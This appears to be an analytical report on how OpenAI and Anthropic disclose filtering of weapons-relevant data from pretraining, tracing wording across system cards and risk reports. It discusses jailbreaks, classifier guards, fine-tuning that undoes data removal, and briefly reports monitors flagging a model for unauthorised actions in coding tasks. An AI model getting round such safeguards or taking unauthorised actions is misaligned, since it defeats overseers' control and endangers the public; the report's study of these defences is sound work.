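# What closed-model developers say about filtering weapons-relevant data from pretraining

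## What are hazardous-data filtering statements, and where do they appear?

Companies train large language models on text from the web, books, scientific papers and other sources, and they usually remove some of that text first. Some of what they remove may be hazardous data, which is text that could materially help someone make or use a weapon, especially a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) one. A filtering statement is any published sentence in which a developer says what it removed from its training data. These statements matter most for closed models, which a developer offers only through its own or licensed services, without publishing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Outsiders cannot inspect a closed model's data or weights, so they depend heavily on what the developer chooses to write.

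The wording of these statements can vary a lot. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) lists what the company's filters were meant to catch, "harmful content or information hazards, including CSAM, hateful content, violence, and CBRN" (CSAM is child sexual abuse material). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". OpenAI's list includes CBRN weapons, but Anthropic's sentence names only two techniques, and a reader cannot tell from it whether the classification had anything to do with weapons. The two companies may have filtered their data in similar or very different ways.

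### How a data filter works

Models are trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, including what it refuses. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that pretraining gives a model capabilities more or less indiscriminately and that post-training mostly draws them out in usable form. If so, a model that refuses questions about nerve agents still has whatever it learned about them in pretraining, and someone with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the refusal) may be able to extract it.

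Pretraining data filtering removes documents from the corpus before the model trains on them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this a "capability limitation" measure in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) and groups it with unlearning, which tries to remove specific knowledge after training. Closed-model developers can also block dangerous requests as they arrive, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues argue in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that such blocking is unlikely to stop every attack, and that keeping the knowledge out of the model is a useful second line of defence.

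Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe the basic procedure in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, an Anthropic research post. A classifier scores every document for harmfulness, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold removes more documents.

To see what choosing a threshold involves, suppose a corpus holds one million documents, 1,000 of them hazardous, and a classifier scores every document from 0 to 1.

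| Filter threshold (invented) | Hazardous documents removed | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 700 | 300 | 800 |
| 0.4 | 950 | 50 | 8,550 |

The 300 hazardous documents missed at the higher threshold might include a thesis that describes a dangerous procedure in ordinary vocabulary. The 8,550 harmless documents removed at the lower threshold might include vaccine reviews, histories of the Manhattan Project and hospital guides to treating anthrax. Engineers measure these errors with recall and precision. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches, which is 70% at the higher threshold and 95% at the lower one. Precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous, which falls from 47% to 10%. A better classifier removes fewer harmless documents at the same recall, but with any given classifier the developer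 has to decide how much harmless science to give up to catch more hazardous documents.

O'Brien and colleagues published figures for a filter of this kind. They wanted to train language models that lacked certain biology knowledge, which served as a harmless proxy for bioweapons knowledge. The filter first searched each document for 6,178 technical terms and sent any document containing two or more of them to a classifier. About 92% of pretraining documents didn't reach the classifier, which kept filtering under 1% of the computation used in training. On labelled test documents, the keyword search flagged 98% of the targets (the documents it was meant to catch), but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were targets. More than a third of the test documents were targets. Targets are far rarer in ordinary web text, so precision there was presumably much lower.

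O'Brien and colleagues filtered the same corpus for the same hazard in two ways, and the amounts removed differed by a factor of nine. Keyword search alone removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, while adding the classifier with a threshold of 0.5 reduced that to 0.94%. A developer could truthfully describe either version as "we filtered biological weapons content".

The amount of text a filter removes at a time also matters. A document filter must keep or discard a whole document, even if only one passage is dangerous. Rathi and Radford instead removed individual tokens, using medical knowledge as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest token-filtered model did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with roughly 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. These models were small by commercial standards (1.8 billion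 parameters), and medicine is a much broader target than weapons, so the exact ratios may not apply to weapons filtering in commercial models.

Whatever its threshold, filtering also can't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions about the removed subject when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. A model with a search tool may therefore recover some of the information its developer removed.

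### Four meanings of "filter"

Developers use the word "filter" for at least four different practices, and a loose sentence can cover any of them.

Quality filtering and deduplication remove spam, badly extracted pages and repeated copies to make the model more capable, and need not have a safety purpose. They often use classifiers too. For example, model-based filtering had helped improve the quality of the public web corpus that O'Brien and colleagues started from. The word "classification" in a system card is therefore weak evidence of a safety filter.

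Developers also remove illegal or sexual content, and often personal data. OpenAI's GPT-4o card describes a filter for explicit images and processing that reduces personal information in separate entries, neither of which relates to weapons.

Removing weapons-relevant text is a separate task, and it is the subject of this report. It is harder than removing duplicates because much of the relevant text is legal, respectable and useful. A paper on how a virus spreads between mammals may help both a vaccine designer and an attacker.

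Finally, a developer can run a safety classifier on a deployed model's conversations, blocking dangerous questions or answers as they occur. This meaning of "filtering" is the easiest to confuse with filtering training data, partly because the same tools can do both. OpenAI used its moderation technology to screen both GPT-4o's training data and transcripts of what users and the model said aloud. The "real-time classifier guards" that Anthropic lists among Opus 5's protections against chemical and biological misuse are guards on conversations. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which appears in *AI Act Documents*, lists "filtering and cleaning training data" and filtering a model's inputs and outputs as separate examples of safety measures.

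Many developers test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training or other safeguards, to find out what the model can do. Conversation filters have no effect on that version, but gaps in its knowledge from data filtering remain. A developer could remove duplicates, delete every illegal image and screen every conversation, and still train its model on all the weapons-relevant text its crawler found.

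### Where developers make these statements

Filtering statements turn up in six kinds of document, each written for its own purpose.

- System cards accompany most major releases and describe a model's training, testing and safeguards. Google's "model cards" do the same job.
- Technical reports explain a model's design, training and benchmark results, mainly to other researchers.
- Risk reports assess a developer's models together. Anthropic publishes them on a separate schedule from its system cards, and uses them to discuss its safeguards in depth.
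- Safety frameworks are standing policies that set out in advance which capabilities or risks call for which safeguards. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, names training data filtering among the safety measures in a framework of this kind.
- Research posts report experiments, usually with methods and numbers. A good result in one does not commit the developer to using the method in a product.
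- Legally required summaries give the public an outline of the training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the EU version exists to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. It covers the removal of illegal content, a category that would not obviously include a lawful virology paper.

Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice also agree to send a report on each model to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The public may never see these reports. According to the text in *AI Act Documents*, each one must describe the training data, all the safety measures and their limitations. Regulators may therefore have a fuller account of some filters than any system card provides.

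If a document doesn't mention data filtering, the significance of that omission depends on the document's purpose. A developer has little reason to mention nerve agents in a training-data summary written for copyright holders. But if it has a data filter and thinks the filter works, it has good reason to say so in a risk report arguing that a chemical or biological catastrophe is unlikely.

### Six tests for reading a statement

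In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues surveyed frontier developers' public mentions of filtering and found that none gave precise details of what the developer had filtered, how, how much, or how it had judged success. Their criticism can be divided into six tests that a reader can apply to any filtering statement. The tests are only a reading aid, and no developer has agreed to them as a standard.

1. Does the developer name the hazard? "Harmful content" might mean hate speech. "CBRN" is much narrower, and so is "CB" (chemical and biological only), which some newer documents use.

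2. Does it name the training stage? Cleaning the comparatively small datasets used in post-training leaves the model's pretraining knowledge in place. Even within pretraining the treatment can vary: for some of their models, O'Brien and colleagues used one filter on the main corpus and a more selective one on the higher-quality text they saved for the end.

3. Does it give the method? A keyword list, a trained classifier and human review make different mistakes, and Rathi and Radford's results suggest that the choice between documents and tokens can matter enormously.

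4. Does it give the criteria or the threshold? Developers of biological models, which train on genetic or protein sequences instead of prose, have sometimes been quite exact. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Evo 2, a model whose training data exclude the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have nuclei). A biologist can check whether a given virus belongs to that class. English prose comes with no such taxonomy, so a developer's written definition of "hazardous" has to do that work.

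5. Does it report the amount removed? A share of documents or tokens gives some idea of whether the filter was broad or narrow, as the gap between 0.94% and 8.42% illustrates. It does not show whether the filter took out the right documents.

6. Does it report a measured effect? The best evidence is a paired comparison, in which the developer trains two otherwise matched models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. On a multiple-choice test of the stand-in biology, where guessing would score 25%, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 43% and their most heavily filtered one 35%. The average on general-knowledge tests barely moved, from 56.1% to 55.5%. Without the unfiltered twin, a score of 35% could just as well come from a weak model.

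OpenAI's GPT-4o sentence does reasonably well on the first three tests because it names CBRN, appears in a passage on pretraining, and mentions classifiers, but it gives no threshold, amount or effect. Anthropic's Opus 5 sentence gives only a method, in very broad terms. Yet eleven months earlier, when Chen and colleagues wrote about an experiment for Anthropic, they reported the hazard, the stage, the method, a threshold and a measured effect.

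A developer may have a good filter even if its statement fails all six tests or it publishes nothing. Repeating a developer's claim also doesn't confirm it. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier labs use basic data filtering, but the sources they cite for this are the developers' own documents.

Developers have at least one good reason to withhold some details, since a full list of removed documents would show an attacker what to read. That reason doesn't apply to every detail of the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they filtered out but published their code, their thresholds, the share of text removed and the test scores.

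## What has OpenAI said, from GPT-4 to GPT-6?

OpenAI's system cards have two sections where a statement about filtering would fit. A short one near the front covers the model's data and training. A later one applies the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards they call for, and often lists mitigations. The two sections have not always matched. OpenAI mentioned CBRN filtering in the data section of the GPT-4o card in August 2024, but left it out of that section in the next month's card. It still listed CBRN filtering as a mitigation in February 2025. In the September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentioned it neither in the data section nor among the biological safeguards.

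### GPT-4o and the Moderation API

OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card on August 8, 2024, building on its safety work for GPT-4. In it, OpenAI writes that most of its effective testing and mitigation happens after pretraining, because filtering the data "alone cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms". It still describes filtering as an additional layer of defence that helps keep harmful information out of its datasets.

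The caveat is right about much of biology, because a document filter can't determine whether a virology paper will help a vaccine designer or an attacker. Filtering makes more sense for a working nerve agent recipe, which is dangerous whoever reads it. OpenAI could therefore doubt filtering as a general solution and still think it worthwhile for CBRN.

The card then lists four kinds of filtering. Only the first, which uses the Moderation API and safety classifiers, includes CBRN. It also covers "information hazards", meaning true information that can cause harm when it spreads. Another uses digital fingerprints to remove from the training data every copy of the pictures that people had asked OpenAI not to train on. This statement is much more exact than the one about weapons, because anyone with the list of pictures could in principle say what should be missing.

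OpenAI's Moderation API scores text against several categories of harmful content. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) gives a threshold for a different use of the API, a jailbreaking contest for o1, which was released four months after the GPT-4o card. In that contest, OpenAI counted an answer about violence or self-harm as a successful attack if it triggered the API at 0.8 or more. OpenAI gave no threshold for GPT-4o's data filter. It also didn't say which tool screened for which hazard, so the Moderation API, the separate classifiers, or both could have filtered the weapons text.

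OpenAI rated GPT-4o low risk in three of the framework's four categories, including CBRN, and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion. It described this filter as part of ordinary data cleaning before it thought its models posed more than a low CBRN risk.

### CBRN moves to the mitigation lists

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first of its "o-series" reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The *o1 system card* for these models mentions the same two tools but gives a shorter list of targets: "harmful or sensitive content, including explicit materials such as CSAM". It omits hateful content, violence, information hazards and CBRN, which were on the earlier list. Strictly speaking, OpenAI retracted nothing, because "including" introduces an example and weapons text is presumably sensitive, but someone who read only this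 sentence would have no particular reason to think of weapons.

OpenAI used the same sentence for the full o1 model in December. Thirteen pages later in the same card, it listed "filtering harmful training data (e.g., removing sensitive CBRN content)" under "broader pre-training mitigations". It said it was strengthening its safeguards because its ratings for CBRN and persuasion had recently risen to Medium, the second of the framework's four levels.

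OpenAI mentioned only CSAM in the data section and CBRN in the mitigation list of the same document about the same model. So if a later card's data section doesn't mention weapons, OpenAI may still have filtered weapons data.

The o1 wording is ambiguous. "Broader" could mean broader than GPT-4o's filter or refer to the whole set of pretraining measures, which also included a filter for personal information. "Sensitive" is even vaguer. OpenAI described scientific literature as a key component of o1's public data, and the model's private data included paywalled content and specialised archives. This data would contain a lot of legitimate virology and toxicology, and OpenAI didn't explain which parts counted as sensitive.

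The next card, the *OpenAI o3-mini System Card* of January 31, 2025, came slightly closer to a definition. It described "removing sensitive content that could enable CBRN proliferation" (OpenAI, 2025). Proliferation is the spread of weapons or of the means to make them, so this wording describes the content by what it could help someone do. A history of the Manhattan Project is CBRN content in a loose sense, but it would enable very little proliferation. The card's data section replaced "CSAM" with "sexual content involving a minor" and again did not mention weapons.

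OpenAI listed the o3-mini filter under mitigations "introduced in o-series", although it had already reported filtering GPT-4o's data for CBRN, and GPT-4o is not an o-series model. The o-series may have received a new filter, which would fit the word "broader" in the o1 card. Or OpenAI may have used the heading loosely to cover both old and new measures. It is unclear from the wording whether the filter changed between generations.

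OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (February 25, 2025) repeats the o3-mini line about filtering almost word for word. The card's data section describes new browsing datasets and how OpenAI graded the model's work on them, but doesn't mention filtering. Deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, runs on an early version of o3, so the filtering line presumably refers to that model's pretraining.

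Deep research can search the web, so it may recover some of the information that the filter removed. OpenAI found that browsing improved the model's performance on a set of virology troubleshooting questions because the model could find useful information online. The questions and their answers were not on the web, so the improvement came from relevant biology that the model found there. Keeping the filtered information from the model would therefore also require controlling what the search tool returns.

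### The criterion in the GPT-4.5 card

Two days after the deep research card, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest language model. The data section of the *OpenAI GPT-4.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) again gave sexual content involving a minor as the only example of harmful material. OpenAI wrote in the mitigation list that it had filtered out "a highly targeted set of CBRN proliferation data" because the data had "limited or no legitimate use".

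This is the most informative sentence about weapons filtering in these cards because it gives a criterion. OpenAI was looking for text that could help with proliferation and has little legitimate use. That would include a terrorist manual on dispersing a toxin, but not a vaccine paper or most work on how viruses spread between mammals, even if an attacker could learn from it.

A filter like this favours precision over recall. It should remove few harmless documents, which protects the model's usefulness to scientists, but it will leave in much text that has both good and bad uses. O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter had a much broader target, since they wanted their models to lack a whole area of knowledge. OpenAI's wording suggests it wanted to remove the worst documents and keep the rest of the field.

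"Limited" legitimate use could be a fairly loose standard, unlike "no legitimate use", which is strict. Even attack manuals have a limited legitimate use, for example, because some defensive researchers need to study them. OpenAI didn't say who judged what met the criterion, whether it removed individual documents or whole websites, or how much text it removed. It is also unclear whether "highly targeted" describes a narrower filter than the one in the o3-mini and deep research cards, or the same filter in more careful words.

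OpenAI still rated GPT-4.5 Medium for CBRN after finding that the model could help experts with operational planning for reproducing a known biological threat. An unfiltered GPT-4.5 might have helped them more, so the rating doesn't show that the filter failed. OpenAI published no comparison with an unfiltered version.

Some of these cards compare "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" versions of a model, but the comparison probably doesn't show the effect of data filtering. According to the o1 card, pre-mitigation models differ in their post-training and lack the additional safety training of the released models. The o3-mini card adds that OpenAI trained these versions to be helpful and not to refuse. Later cards call such models "helpful-only", and they presumably share the released version's filtered pretraining.

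On long questions about creating biological threats, OpenAI found that the pre-mitigation deep research model scored above 20% in every category without browsing. The released model reliably refused and scored zero on the steps needed for physical success, so the gap between the two reflects refusals. OpenAI concluded that its pre-mitigation models seemed able to synthesise information relevant to biological risk, which means the filter had left enough information for them to do so.

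### The same sentence for o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) again mentions the Moderation API, safety classifiers and the example of sexual content involving a minor in its data section. In earlier cards, OpenAI wrote that it used these tools "to prevent the use of" harmful content, but here it wrote that it uses them "to help prevent" its use. The new claim is more modest and more accurate, since no classifier catches everything, but the change is too slight to indicate a different filter.

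A larger change came from the Preparedness Framework. This was the first card under the framework's second version, which tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The earlier version had a CBRN category. The new heading omits radiological and nuclear weapons, so the term "CBRN" could become rarer in OpenAI's cards without any change to the training data.

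Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reused the three filtering sentences from the o3 card word for word. OpenAI had concluded that o3 and o4-mini fell below the High threshold for biological and chemical capability, but it treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family, as High. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

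OpenAI used identical filtering language for models above and below its own danger threshold. The sentence looks like standard text carried from one release to the next. It probably describes the company's general pipeline accurately enough, but it wouldn't reliably show a change made for one model.

### GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026 the standard text had shrunk to one sentence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the data as diverse and "filtered through our data processing pipeline, including to reduce personal information". The text no longer mentions the sources of the data, the Moderation API, the safety classifiers, the aim of mitigating risks or the example of sexual content involving a minor. For GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models added to the card later that month, OpenAI wrote only that they use "the same types of data and training" as Astra.

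The table compares what OpenAI wrote in the data sections alone.

| Model | Date of card | Harmful content given as an example | Filtering tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | CSAM, hateful content, violence, CBRN | Moderation API, safety classifiers |
| o1-preview, o1-mini | September 2024 | CSAM | Moderation API, safety classifiers |
| o1 | December 2024 | CSAM | Moderation API, safety classifiers |
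| o3-mini | January 2025 | Sexual content involving a minor | Moderation API, safety classifiers |
| Deep research | February 2025 | No filtering described | No filtering described |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Sexual content involving a minor | Moderation API, safety classifiers |
| o3, o4-mini | April 2025 | Sexual content involving a minor | Moderation API, safety classifiers |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Sexual content involving a minor | Moderation API, safety classifiers |
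| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | None | A "data processing pipeline" |

The o1 card is a reason to check Astra's safeguards section before concluding anything from its data section. OpenAI treats Astra as High for biological and chemical capability and describes its protections at length. It trained the model to respond safely to prompts that could assist biological misuse. For some higher-risk uses, classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer for a separate check of whether it is harmful. A fast classifier scans every conversation for biological and chemical topics and passes what it flags to a second model, which can block the response. OpenAI also tests for jailbreaks, restricts or bans suspicious accounts, gives vetted life-science organisations wider access, and secures the model's weights.

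None of these measures removes anything from the pretraining corpus. The only training data OpenAI describes in its biology safeguards is data it added in post-training to teach the model what to refuse. This data consists of real and synthetic examples based on threat scenarios that cover a broad range of dangerous agents and high-risk laboratory work.

OpenAI calls this account a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which contains further details that OpenAI considers unsuitable for publication, including information that could help attackers. Those details might include a data filter. But it would be strange to keep its existence secret, since OpenAI had announced one in several earlier cards and knowing only that a filter exists would help an attacker very little.

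### Astra's pretraining data and alignment

OpenAI did make one new claim about Astra's pretraining data. In the card's overview, OpenAI writes that its work to improve Astra's alignment ranged from "the composition of our pre-training data" to the way it graded the model in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's launch post, has the same sentence. The claim is about alignment, but it could easily be mistaken for a successor to the old CBRN line because both concern pretraining data and appear under safety.

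Alignment is about what a model tends to do: whether it stays within the limits its users set, tells the truth about its work and leaves safety controls alone. A developer could improve it by adding examples of careful behaviour to the corpus, or by removing stories in which AI systems deceive people, without changing what the model knows about anthrax. Filtering weapons text is about what a model knows how to do, and a model that had never read about anthrax could still lie to its users.

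"Composition" is also a broad word, covering what OpenAI added, what it removed and how much of each kind of text it used. OpenAI might have removed some weapons material, but it doesn't claim so. The card's section on training Astra's values gives more detail about teaching the model to apply the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, but doesn't explain what changed in the pretraining data.

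OpenAI's evidence is also about behaviour. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour 34 times, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is meaningful, but the two models differ in many ways, and OpenAI doesn't report how much of the improvement came from the data. A count of unauthorised actions in coding tasks also can't be used to tell whether the model had lost any knowledge of weapons.

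For weapons risk, the distinction between aligning a model and keeping knowledge out of it matters most when a safeguard fails. OpenAI acknowledges in the Astra card that some universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request, probably exist for any model built with deep learning. Better alignment may make such a jailbreak harder to find, but once an attacker has one, only gaps in the model's knowledge limit what they can get from it.

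### A change of practice or a shorter document?

Either OpenAI cut back its weapons filtering between 2024 and 2026, or it kept filtering and wrote less about it. The second explanation accounts much better for the lack of any mention of weapons in the data sections, because in the system cards for o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5, OpenAI left weapons out of the data section but reported a CBRN filter elsewhere in the same document.

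The Astra sentence is also too short to indicate a specific change. OpenAI dropped its references to the Moderation API and to sexual content involving minors at the same time, and it is very hard to believe that the company stopped removing child abuse material from its training data. The shorter sentence therefore doesn't show that OpenAI stopped removing weapons text either.

The omission of data filtering from the safeguards section is harder to explain as editing, because that section has room for details such as the estimated 200,000 GPU-hours used in one part of OpenAI's automated jailbreak testing. In early 2025, OpenAI put data filtering first in its lists of mitigations for models it rated Medium. Astra is rated higher, so an effective filter would be more relevant to the argument that it is safe to release. The change in terminology from CBRN to "biological and chemical" doesn't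 explain the omission, because OpenAI could have described a biological and chemical filter.

OpenAI may have stopped filtering its pretraining data, or narrowed the filter until it was no longer worth mentioning. A plausible motive is its Trusted Access for Biology Research programme, which gives vetted organisations higher-risk outputs that could serve both medicine and weapons work. A broad data filter would work against the programme, because the model can provide those outputs only if it has the relevant knowledge. Conversation filters let OpenAI give a vaccine laboratory access while blocking everyone else, whereas a gap left by pretraining affects all users. The narrow data filter described in the GPT-4.5 card would interfere much less, since it targeted text with little legitimate use.

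But OpenAI could also have kept the narrow filter and stopped counting it as an important safeguard. Its account of the biological threat supports this. OpenAI thinks a main obstacle for novices trying to produce a known pathogen is practical laboratory skill, especially the unwritten know-how and troubleshooting that scientists learn by doing. It expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. Much of the knowledge behind that help comes from ordinary biology, which a "highly targeted" filter would leave in place. Removing the worst manuals would still be sensible, but it wouldn't do much to stop a model from helping someone troubleshoot a failing cell culture.

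This second account seems somewhat more likely. Keeping the filter described in the GPT-4.5 card would take little effort, and a developer loses very little by removing text that has almost no legitimate use. The absence of data filtering from Astra's safeguards is better evidence that OpenAI no longer relies on it for its safety argument than that OpenAI has stopped doing it. It is not strong evidence for either, since the o-series cards show that OpenAI can easily include a statement in one part of its documents and omit it from another.

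OpenAI could settle the question by saying whether it ran the CBRN filter it described in February 2025 on Astra's corpus. The share of text removed in each generation would show whether the filter had narrowed. Ordinary biology scores would help much less, because a model can improve at virology while a narrow filter still removes weapons manuals. A useful test would be to ask a helpful-only version of Astra about the filtered material and compare its answers with those of a matched model trained on that material.

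## What do Anthropic's system cards and risk reports say?

Anthropic's sentence about filtering doesn't mention weapons and has hardly changed, while OpenAI's wording changed a lot between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic disclosed that it had removed training data to make one released model, Claude Opus 4.6, less dangerous. The disclosure is in a short note under a table of biology tests, 83 pages into a risk report, and the report's visible lists of safeguards don't include the removal.

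### The training-data paragraph

The Opus 5 card's sentence about "deduplication and classification" dates back at least to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, published in February 2025. Seventeen months later, Anthropic changed the sentence to the past tense for Opus 5 and kept both examples. Anthropic used it again in September 2026, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are a single model with two sets of safeguards.

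Anthropic revised the text around the filtering sentence. For 3.7 Sonnet, it listed data from third parties, labelling services and paid contractors, and added that it had not trained the Claude 3 models on users' prompts or outputs. The Opus 5 paragraph omits that assurance and adds synthetic data from other models. Anthropic probably kept the filtering sentence because it is still true, but it would be true of almost any large training pipeline. Anthropic does not explain what its classifiers look for in any of the three paragraphs.

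Anthropic is a little more specific on its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices. Its voluntary commitments page, updated the day before the Opus 5 card was published, says that Anthropic applies "CSAM and other safety filters to some of our datasets". The "other" filters might cover weapons, but the sentence is in a passage on child safety, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the only target Anthropic names. Anthropic also doesn't specify whether the filtered datasets include the main web corpus. In a later section on terrorist content, it describes expert testing and monitoring but doesn't mention training data.

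Anthropic used nearly identical filtering language for 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 5, even as its estimate of the danger rose. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) determine how much protection each model gets. The company released 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2, its baseline, although the model had helped people somewhat in trials on stand-ins for CBRN tasks. In response, Anthropic sped up its work on "targeted classifiers and monitoring systems" and warned that its next model might well need ASL-3. Opus 5 has ASL-3 protections. OpenAI also used nearly identical filtering language for o3 and GPT-5, which it considered very different in risk.

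### Protections against chemical and biological misuse

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain known weapons and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

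In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says it stopped using the term "CBRN" for this analysis because it thinks knowledge can speed up chemical and biological work much more than radiological or nuclear work, where the main obstacle is getting the materials. If so, data filtering should be most useful for chemical and biological weapons, because removing text makes little difference to someone who can't get plutonium. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the Frontier Compliance Framework it uses to meet legal requirements still covers all four hazards.

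In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic lists the protections it applies at CB-1. The February report describes how they worked for earlier models:

- Real-time classifier guards monitor prompts and answers and block information that would help someone build a weapon.
- Access controls govern who can use a model without those guards. Anthropic vets these users manually, and one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions.
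- A bug bounty pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak. For threat intelligence, Anthropic also hires firms to search the dark web for jailbreaks and stolen access keys.
- Rapid response covers the fixes Anthropic can make once it learns of a jailbreak.
- Security controls make it harder to steal the model's weights.

None of these changes what the model learned in pretraining. Anthropic doesn't mention data filtering in the card's chemical and biological section, even though it concedes there that the remaining risk is "low but still not negligible".

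The February report has a similar gap. Anthropic considers eight ways an attacker might get sustained help with a known weapon, such as finding a jailbreak, abusing an exemption or stealing the weights, and redacts one of them. For the other seven, it never argues that the model would lack the necessary knowledge. It argues instead that the attack would be hard to carry out or easy to detect, or that a jailbreak would make the model's answers worse.

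According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its blocking classifiers had not covered these chats between May 2025 and April 2026. These classifiers filter conversations, so the story doesn't show whether Anthropic filtered its training data. But the lapse shows why data filtering might matter as a second safeguard, because any gaps it had left in the models' knowledge would have remained while the classifiers were off.

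The card comes close to stating a criterion for which content Anthropic blocks in conversations. For chemical weapons, Anthropic maintains "blocking classifiers for high-priority non-dual-use" content, meaning content without a substantial peaceful use. OpenAI described its GPT-4.5 data filter in similar terms. Anthropic could apply the same standard to a pretraining corpus, but it doesn't claim to have done so.

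Anthropic also doesn't cite missing knowledge when it explains why Opus 5 falls short of CB-2. Its example is a 24-hour test in which a model had to design 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5, a stronger model, delivered all 30. One run of an early version of Opus 5 produced 17 and stopped trying to distinguish the two targets, while another produced none and went silent for the last eight hours. Anthropic blames the model's tendency to check its own work excessively. That is a weakness in how it carries out long projects, and a later model could overcome it without learning more biology.

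### The data Anthropic removed from Opus 4.6's training

The clearest statement is about Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Under a table of test results in that month's Risk Report, Anthropic notes that the model's capabilities "were somewhat hampered by our deliberate removal of some training data". Anthropic removed the data to lower dangerous capabilities. It adds that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo the removal by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new data).

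So Anthropic has filtered at least one commercial model's training data for safety, and it believes the filtering had an effect. The note is in the chapter on new chemical and biological weapons, directly below a set of biology tests, so the removed data very likely concerned biology, and perhaps chemistry too. Anthropic doesn't specify the hazard, training stage, method, criteria or amount of data in the note. The word "removal" suggests a pretraining filter, but Anthropic could also have removed material from a post-training dataset.

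The phrase "somewhat hampered" implies that Anthropic measured or estimated the effect, but Anthropic gives no number for it. A paired comparison would have required training a second Opus 4.6, which would be extremely expensive, so Anthropic may have extrapolated from smaller models instead. Chen and colleagues had published a paired comparison for CBRN text six months earlier, but Anthropic doesn't link that experiment to Opus 4.6.

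Opus 4.6 still knew a lot of biology. On a test of creatively engineering harmless biological agents, it scored 0.603, while people with PhDs scored 0.14. It also slightly beat the human baseline on a set of hard problems in computational biology. These results could fit either a narrow filter that removed only the most dangerous material or a broader filter that didn't work very well. Without a comparison model, it's hard to tell which.

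Anthropic seems to have written the note as a warning about its test results. Its case that Opus 4.6 poses little risk of helping with new weapons depends on the model's abilities being limited. If a thief could restore some missing abilities by fine-tuning, the tests would understate the danger from stolen weights. Even here, Anthropic doesn't present the removal as a safeguard. The chapter's summary lists only "ongoing capabilities monitoring" under current risk mitigations.

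This seems to understate how much data removal helps against jailbreaks. Someone who jailbreaks Opus 4.6 through Anthropic's website doesn't have the weights and can't freely retrain the model, so they would have to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt or find it with a search tool. The fine-tuning problem therefore weakens data removal much more as a defence against theft of the weights than as a defence against jailbreaks.

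In the same report, Anthropic lists protections for its less capable models, and writes that in its fine-tuning products "data is filtered for harmfulness". This refers to the examples customers supply to adapt a Claude model. The filtering stops customers from training harmful behaviour into a model, and is separate from any filtering of Anthropic's own pretraining corpus.

Anthropic might have said more about data removal in the parts of the report it redacted. These include a section at the end of the list of ASL-3 safeguards, an appendix, and one item in a list of changes since May 2025. Anthropic says it redacted the first two for public safety. The redacted passages may have nothing to do with training data. Anthropic mentions the removal openly elsewhere in the report, so it would have had little reason to redact more than the details.

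The Opus 4.6 note may not apply to later models. Anthropic doesn't repeat it in the biology section of the Opus 5 card, and it may have changed its training data between the two models. The standard sentence about "deduplication and classification" would not reflect a change in whether Anthropic removes weapons data, since it reads almost the same in cards from before and after Opus 4.6.

### Why data removal plays so small a part

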